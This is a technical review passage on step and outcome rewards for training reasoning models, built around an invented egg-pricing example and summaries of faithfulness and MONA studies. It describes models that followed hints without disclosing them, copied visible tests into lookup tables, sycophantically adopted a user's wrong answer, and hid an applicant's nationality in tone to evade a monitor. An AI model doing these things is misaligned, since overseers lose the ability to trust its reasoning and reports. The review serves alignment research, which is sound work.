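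Researchers are also applying step rewards to tasks where more than the final answer matters. *FaithMed* (2026) trains medical models by rewarding them at each step for asking a suitable question, looking for evidence, and appraising and applying what they find. It compares each step's score only with the scores of steps taken in similar situations. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) scores the steps of data-analysis agents and proposes using the scores to select results and to train the agents.

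Many current designs mix step and outcome rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared several mixtures on small models solving maths problems. Step rewards alone gave the highest accuracy, 64% compared with 33% before training, but also the most long-winded traces. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward produced the largest share of valid traces, 60%. The trace analysis used only 45 questions, so small differences between mixtures mean little.

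It is not publicly known how much the leading commercial models depend on step rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that OpenAI is believed to have used step rewards for its o1 and o3 reasoning models, but this belief is based on the company's earlier research and a general description of o1's training. OpenAI has not disclosed the full method.

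## What step rewards teach a model that has already chosen its answer

Step rewards score the steps a model writes. Studies of reasoning traces suggest that a model has sometimes settled on an answer before it starts writing, in which case its most important decision comes before any step the reward can score. Much of what we can say about this case is inference, because the planning studies didn't train models on step rewards, but a few training experiments test parts of it.

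### The egg problem with a hint

The right answer to the farmer's egg problem is 38 euros. Suppose the user now says they got 36, and the model adopts that answer while reading the prompt. It writes three sound steps, then a faulty fourth step that leads to 36. In a second case, the user suggests 38 and the model adopts that instead.

Let V again be the probability that the solution will end in the correct answer. Before step 1, V is 0.1 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, and the first three steps don't change it. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

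| Step | Fixed on 36: correctness reward | Fixed on 36: progress reward | Fixed on 38: correctness reward | Fixed on 38: progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 4 boxes with 6 eggs each. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. 24 − 5 = 19 eggs are left. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. 19 × 2 = 36 (or 38), so that is the answer. | 0 | −0.1 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Total | 3 | −0.1 | 4 | +0.05 |

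In the first case, the correctness reward penalizes only step 4, the false step, which the model wrote because it had already adopted 36. Suppose V would have been 0.75 without the user's suggestion. The suggestion then lowered V by 0.65, to 0.1, before the model wrote anything, and the false step lowered it by only another 0.1. Progress rewards always add up to the outcome minus the starting value of V, so they can't include the drop caused by the suggestion.

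In the second case, the correctness reward gives full credit to steps that made no difference to the answer, and would reward more of them too, while the progress reward gives them almost no credit. Which reward is better depends on what the trace is for. If it is meant to give people a true explanation, it makes sense to reward true steps. A progress reward would not train this model to explain anything, since a row of dots would score as high as the first three steps.

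The progress rewards also depend on which model writes the continuations used to estimate V. A second model that had not seen the user's suggestion might give values of 0.75, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 before steps 1 to 4, and 0 at the end. The progress reward for step 4 would then be −0.95, which would penalise the false step about as clearly as the correctness reward does. But the progress rewards still couldn't penalise the original model for adopting 36, because the first value they use comes after the prompt.

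The egg problem is too easy for this to be likely, since Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from the user's answer only when it couldn't do the calculation. The example better represents harder questions, where the fourth step would be difficult to check.

### How a correctness reward can favour a later mistake

Suppose the model writes 16 traces for the prompt that suggests 36, and all of them end in 36. Eight make a mistake at step 2, writing "4 × 6 = 23", and then correctly work out that 18 eggs are left and bring in 36 euros. The other eight make their mistake at step 4. If the judge treats everything after the first error as incorrect, each trace with the early mistake gets a total reward of 1, and each trace with the late one gets 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so training on these totals gives the early-mistake traces an advantage of −1 and the late-mistake traces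 an advantage of +1.

The model would therefore learn to make its mistake later, even though no trace came closer to the right answer. *Stop Summation* proposes using the lowest step score instead of the total, which would avoid this because both groups would then score 0. An outcome reward would also give both groups the same score, but the model would learn nothing from these 16 traces under either method.

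The model can learn to abandon 36 only if it samples some traces that do so. With a success rate of 0.1, at least one of 16 traces will succeed 81% of the time, but with a rate of 0.001 this happens only 1.6% of the time. Training therefore rewards alternatives less often when the model is more firmly committed to its answer. Sandmann and colleagues raised this difficulty when they compared Leela's learned priors with those of language models.

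### Whether the reward reaches the plan

In the example, step rewards can affect the model's decision even though they only reward or penalise text written after it. The model wrote step 4 by reading hidden states from earlier positions, including those in the prompt, so a reward for step 4 also changes the weights that produced those states.

Let h be the hidden state at the end of the prompt and Aⱼ the advantage that training assigns to token j of the trace. The training signal that reaches h is

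Σ Aⱼ × ∂ log p(token j) / ∂h, summed over all tokens j in the trace

This has the same form as the sum for next-token training, except that the rewards determine the weight and sign of each token's term. If h represents 36 and this made "36" more likely in step 4, penalizing that token will push the network to represent 36 less strongly at h, so training on the steps also trains the plan.

The reply is correct about where the gradient goes, but a raw reward of 0 multiplies the gradient by zero, so training penalises step 4 only when its reward falls below an average used as a baseline. If step 4 earns 0.6 on average, the false version has an advantage of −0.6. With a progress reward, almost every Aⱼ in the table is close to zero, so almost no signal reaches h either. The reply therefore works better for correctness and outcome rewards than for progress rewards.

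A training signal can also reach the right hidden state without teaching the network a better computation. On Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs, the gradient from the loss on the first step could reach every hidden state involved, but the models didn't learn to search backward from the goal.

Wu and colleagues' multiplication model did far worse without this gradient, which is evidence that the gradient matters in ordinary language-model training. Rewards on a reasoning trace act through the same route, but those experiments didn't test how such rewards affect an answer the model has already chosen.

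### A changed plan or only changed wording

Training makes "36" less likely in step 4 by adjusting many weights at once. Some of them cause the model to adopt the user's number, and others turn the adopted number into text. The penalty could therefore lead to either of two outcomes:

- **Changed plan:** the model stops adopting 36 when it reads the prompt, and works out 38.
- **Changed wording:** the model still adopts 36 but writes a fourth step that scores better, such as "selling the remaining eggs brings in 36 euros", which contains no multiplication to check.

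Adding an outcome reward makes the second result less rewarding when the suggestion is wrong. But if the suggestions in the training data are usually right, it rewards the model for adopting them.

The two outcomes can look alike in the trace. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that a reward model that judges reasoning only from its text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from rationalisation after the fact, and warns that such rewards may encourage fluent, confident-sounding rationalisations. This limit applies to judging a single trace, and researchers can learn more by changing the user's suggestion and checking whether the answer still follows it.

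They could also use the methods of the planning studies before and after training. If the plan has changed, a probe at the end of the prompt should no longer predict 36, and patching that position should have less effect on the answer. They would have to train a new probe on the trained model, since the old one might fail only because the network now stores the answer in a different form.

### Step rewards that improve what judges read

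*GRACE* (2026) measured the effect of adding a step reward for faithfulness to training. Here, a faithful step is one that agrees with the documents in the prompt, not one that describes the model's internal computation. The paper used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, either with a reward for task performance alone or with an added reward from a judge that scored individual steps.

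Training with the task reward alone made the 1.7B model better at the task but lowered its average step faithfulness, from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding the step reward led to better task performance and higher faithfulness than the task reward alone at all three model sizes. One of the evaluating judges, Gemma 4 31B, came from a different model family than the judge used in training, so the improvement probably doesn't just reflect a preference peculiar to Qwen models.

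This is direct evidence that step rewards can make visible reasoning agree better with its sources. But both judges read only text, so the experiment can't show whether the models changed how they reached their answers or only how they wrote about them. The better task scores suggest that the change went beyond wording, but don't show whether the models still choose their answers early.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) combines outcome and step rewards differently. Its method gives every token in the trace the same outcome reward if the final answer is wrong, and scores each sentence separately if the answer is right. When a judge finds an unfaithful sentence, the method cuts the trace just before that sentence and has the model continue from there.

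If the judge caught the bent step in the egg problem, this method would keep steps 1 to 3 and generate new versions of step 4. Comparing a good continuation with a bad one gives a clear signal about step 4. But both continuations follow the same prompt and the same three steps, so the comparison by itself holds the model's early choice of 36 constant, and only the gradient through the shared hidden states can change that choice.

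*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many step-reward designs on three model sizes and two datasets without finding an effective one. These included giving separate rewards to reasoning and answer tokens, using language models as judges, and matching intermediate values by rule. Even plausible rewards were specific to one kind of task. For example, a reward for linear algebra differed substantially from one for logical inference.

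### Blocking the route from the prompt to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, come closer to separating a changed plan from changed wording. They trained models by reinforcement learning with outcome rewards and varied which parts of the network's computation the rewards could change. Their experiments therefore test the reply about gradients, but not step rewards.

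In one task, Gemma 3 1B was given multiplication and division problems with a hint such as "A Stanford professor guessed 12". The hint was right 75% of the time, so the outcome reward in ordinary training reinforced copying it. The model increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned the hint in its trace.

The researchers compared ordinary training with four alternatives that used the same kinds of rewards:

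- **Update mask:** during the weight update, the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer tokens can still attend to the prompt, but no gradient flows back through that attention.
- **Trace-only gradient:** the network runs as usual, but only its computation at positions in the trace contributes directly to changes in the weights.
- **Adversarial perturbation:** the update disturbs the prompt's hidden states, so the model has to learn to rely on them less.

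All four made the trace mention the hint much more often. The trace-only gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong. This supports the claim that gradients from later tokens help train how the model uses the prompt. But in this case the gradient had been strengthening the shortcut, so cutting off part of it improved the result.

Mentioning the hint more often could still be only a change in wording. To test this, Jia and colleagues changed the hint in either the prompt or the trace and measured how far the probabilities of the answers moved. They then calculated

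(effect of the trace − effect of the prompt) ÷ (effect of the trace + effect of the prompt)

With ordinary training, this score became increasingly negative, meaning that the hint in the prompt came to matter more than the hint in the trace. With the two masks and the trace-only gradient, the score stayed near or above zero. The adversarial method improved it less consistently. The training therefore changed how information reached the answer as well as what the trace mentioned.

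There are two reasons for caution. The researchers could change a hint only in traces that mentioned it, so part of the difference may reflect how often the hint appeared. More importantly, a model could adopt the professor's number while reading the prompt, write it in the trace and then copy it from there. The answer would then depend on the trace even though the model had chosen it before the first step. The researchers didn't use probes to check when the model settled on its answer.

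The results on two other tasks fit changed wording better:

| Task | Model | Ordinary training | Trace-only gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication and division with hints | Gemma 3 1B | Follows wrong hints more and more, seldom mentions them | Mentions hints much more often and is more accurate when they are wrong |
| Fixing code so that it passes visible tests | Gemma 3 4B and 12B | Often copies the tests' answers into a lookup table, almost never shows this in the trace | Still uses lookup tables, but the trace usually shows them |
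| Maths trained without hints, then tested with wrong ones | Qwen2.5 7B | Follows wrong hints and mentions them less as training continues | Follows them about as often, but the hint appears in about 90% of those traces |

On the coding task, models trained with any of the methods soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. They kept writing lookup tables, and the best methods only made this easier to see in the trace. Unlike the vague fourth step in the egg problem, this change in wording was useful, because a person reading the trace could now spot the cheating.

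The gradient mask made lookup tables more visible on arithmetic but not on the coding task, probably because it blocks only the answer's direct attention to the prompt. The gradient can still reach the prompt through the trace, since the answer attends to the trace and the trace attends to the prompt. The trace-only gradient blocks this path too, but it also stops direct updates at the answer's own positions, so its effects can't be due only to cutting off the prompt.

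### Testing whether a step matters

Another response is to alter a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes. If a model has already chosen its answer, many alterations should not change it.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a statement that contradicts it, has the model rewrite everything that follows, and compares the new answer with the original. In the egg problem, "19 eggs are left" could become "12 eggs are left". If the model still ends on 36, step 3 probably didn't determine the answer. But a model that ends on 38 may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which is good reasoning and doesn't show that the step was useless.

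*LIFT* (2025) keeps the other steps as they were and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

influence of step i = log p(answer | question, original trace) − log p(answer | question, trace with step i changed)

If changing a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, the step's influence is log 3, or about 1.1. This test can understate a step's importance because later steps often repeat its result. If step 3 is changed, the model can still read "19" in step 4. The method then fine-tunes the model to increase the influence of its steps.

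Even removing the whole trace can give a misleading result. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3 wrote that the hint had influenced its answer in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for the other model. But blocking access to the trace changed Qwen3's answer probabilities less than the other model's. A model can therefore state the reason for its answer more often even though the answer depends less on having that reason written down.

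### Rewarding the model for depending on its trace

Several methods turn such tests into a training reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains models to decide whether to intervene or hold back, with the reward

reward = 1 × (1 + 0.3 × dep) if the decision is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Here dep is 1 if the model makes a different decision when its reasoning is cut short, and 0 if it makes the same one. A correct decision earns 1.3 if it needed the full reasoning, and 1 if the model would have made it anyway. In the egg problem, the model that settled on 38 early would get no bonus.

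*CRoS* (2026) also gives a bonus only for correct answers. It uses scrambled traces to measure how much a trace causally contributes to the answer, and reports that this reward improves both accuracy and faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) randomly drops a single step during training, then rewards the model if the answer changes and penalises it if it doesn't.

That paper cites a finding that standard reinforcement learning with checkable answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same. It reports that its own method received 2.4 to 2.7 times less negative reward than training on correctness alone. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, since the method trains the model to increase that reward.

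These rewards target the problem more directly than correctness rewards, because a true step that doesn't affect the answer no longer earns the full reward. However, a careful solution may include a second calculation that confirms the first, so removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Rewarding only steps whose removal changes the answer discourages such checks and could make the reasoning more fragile.

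Even when a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, the model may have chosen that answer before the trace began. In Cox and colleagues' anachronism task, the answers were predictable before the trace began but often changed when the trace contained a mistake. A model could earn a dependence bonus by learning to copy its final answer from the last line of the trace, even if it had chosen what to write there before step 1. It could also learn to give a poor answer whenever its reasoning is cut short. These possibilities follow from how the rewards work, but the papers do not report them as results.

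A stronger design would reward the model during training for relying on its reasoning trace, while researchers separately check whether hidden states at the end of the prompt still determine the answer.

### Limiting how far ahead a reward reaches

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for later rewards as well as its own. With the correctness rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0 from the egg problem, the tokens in steps 1 to 4 would get credit for totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Training therefore favors early steps that make later ones score well.

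Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on

immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. It gets no extra reward if an early action increases the reward from a later one without the overseer noticing. Farquhar and colleagues aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent must combine at least two actions to get an undeserved reward.

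They tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented loan applications. In the first step, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. In the second, the model accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the rewritten version. The data were biased so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

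With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, performance fell sharply with ordinary training, but the change had almost no effect with MONA.

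In this measured case, reinforcement learning taught a model to shape earlier text to suit a later decision, even though each step had its own reward. The monitor wasn't the main cause. The researchers once reversed its reward by accident, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality indirectly.

In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on model-written tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The researchers had told the model at the start to program badly, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

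The method depends on how the overseer judges an action. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish the task and used the result as the approval score. The trained model went back to secretly using nationality, because it learned to influence the frozen model's decision through the tone of its summary. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval based on what actually happens after an action. This excludes step labels computed from sampled continuations, including those of *Math-Shepherd*, and would exclude progress rewards computed the same way.

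### Why MONA doesn't reach a plan inside the network

MONA does not address cases where a model chooses an answer and defends it within a single reply. It defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a whole reasoning trace will often be one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't prevent reward hacking within a single step. One of their examples is sycophancy, and the model in the egg problem does something much like it when it adopts 36.

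If each reasoning sentence is treated as a separate step with its own approval score, step 1 gets no credit for making step 4 look good. But the reward for step 4 can still change how the network computes its hidden states for the prompt, through the gradient described above. The network computes those states before it writes step 1 and can still read them when it writes step 4.

The word "myopic" can hide this difference. Wu and colleagues' myopic training blocks the gradient from later positions to earlier hidden states. MONA limits which rewards an action gets credit for, but doesn't require blocking that gradient. Farquhar and colleagues note that agents trained with MONA can still act over long periods, just as models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs.

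This conclusion is an inference from how MONA and transformers work. In the loan task, the second step had no access to the original application, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a later step reads earlier hidden states directly.

MONA may also prevent an agent from learning a good strategy, because the overseer won't approve of one it doesn't understand. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to start by monitoring those systems more closely.

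### Keeping the evidence out of the reward

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to satisfy it without changing the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect. This applies to a probe of hidden states as well as to a judge that reads the trace. If training penalised the model whenever a probe detected 36 in those states at the end of the prompt, the model might learn to represent 36 in a way the probe can't detect.

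*Why2Speak* therefore uses probes only for evaluation. They measure when a decision becomes readable from hidden states during the reasoning, and whether the reason represented internally matches the one stated in the text. The researchers also replace the reasoning with neutral filler to check whether its content matters or the model just benefits from having some text there. None of these measurements affects the reward, which preserves their value as evidence, but they can't correct a hidden plan by themselves. If the probes reveal a problem, someone has to change the data or the training method.

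OpenAI recommends similar caution with reasoning traces. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. One of its guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. OpenAI describes the guidelines as its current best practices and expects to revise them.

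OpenAI has not always managed to follow this practice. Its report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* concerns training in which graders did read reasoning traces. Redwood Research's review of the report examined the evidence that this had not made the traces less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

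If the trace is hidden from graders, a judge can't read each step and reward it for being correct. Training still shapes the trace, because an outcome reward applies to every token in it and the gradient from the final answer reaches the hidden states in the prompt. In Jia and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the reward checked only the final answer, and the model still learned to follow the hint without mentioning it.
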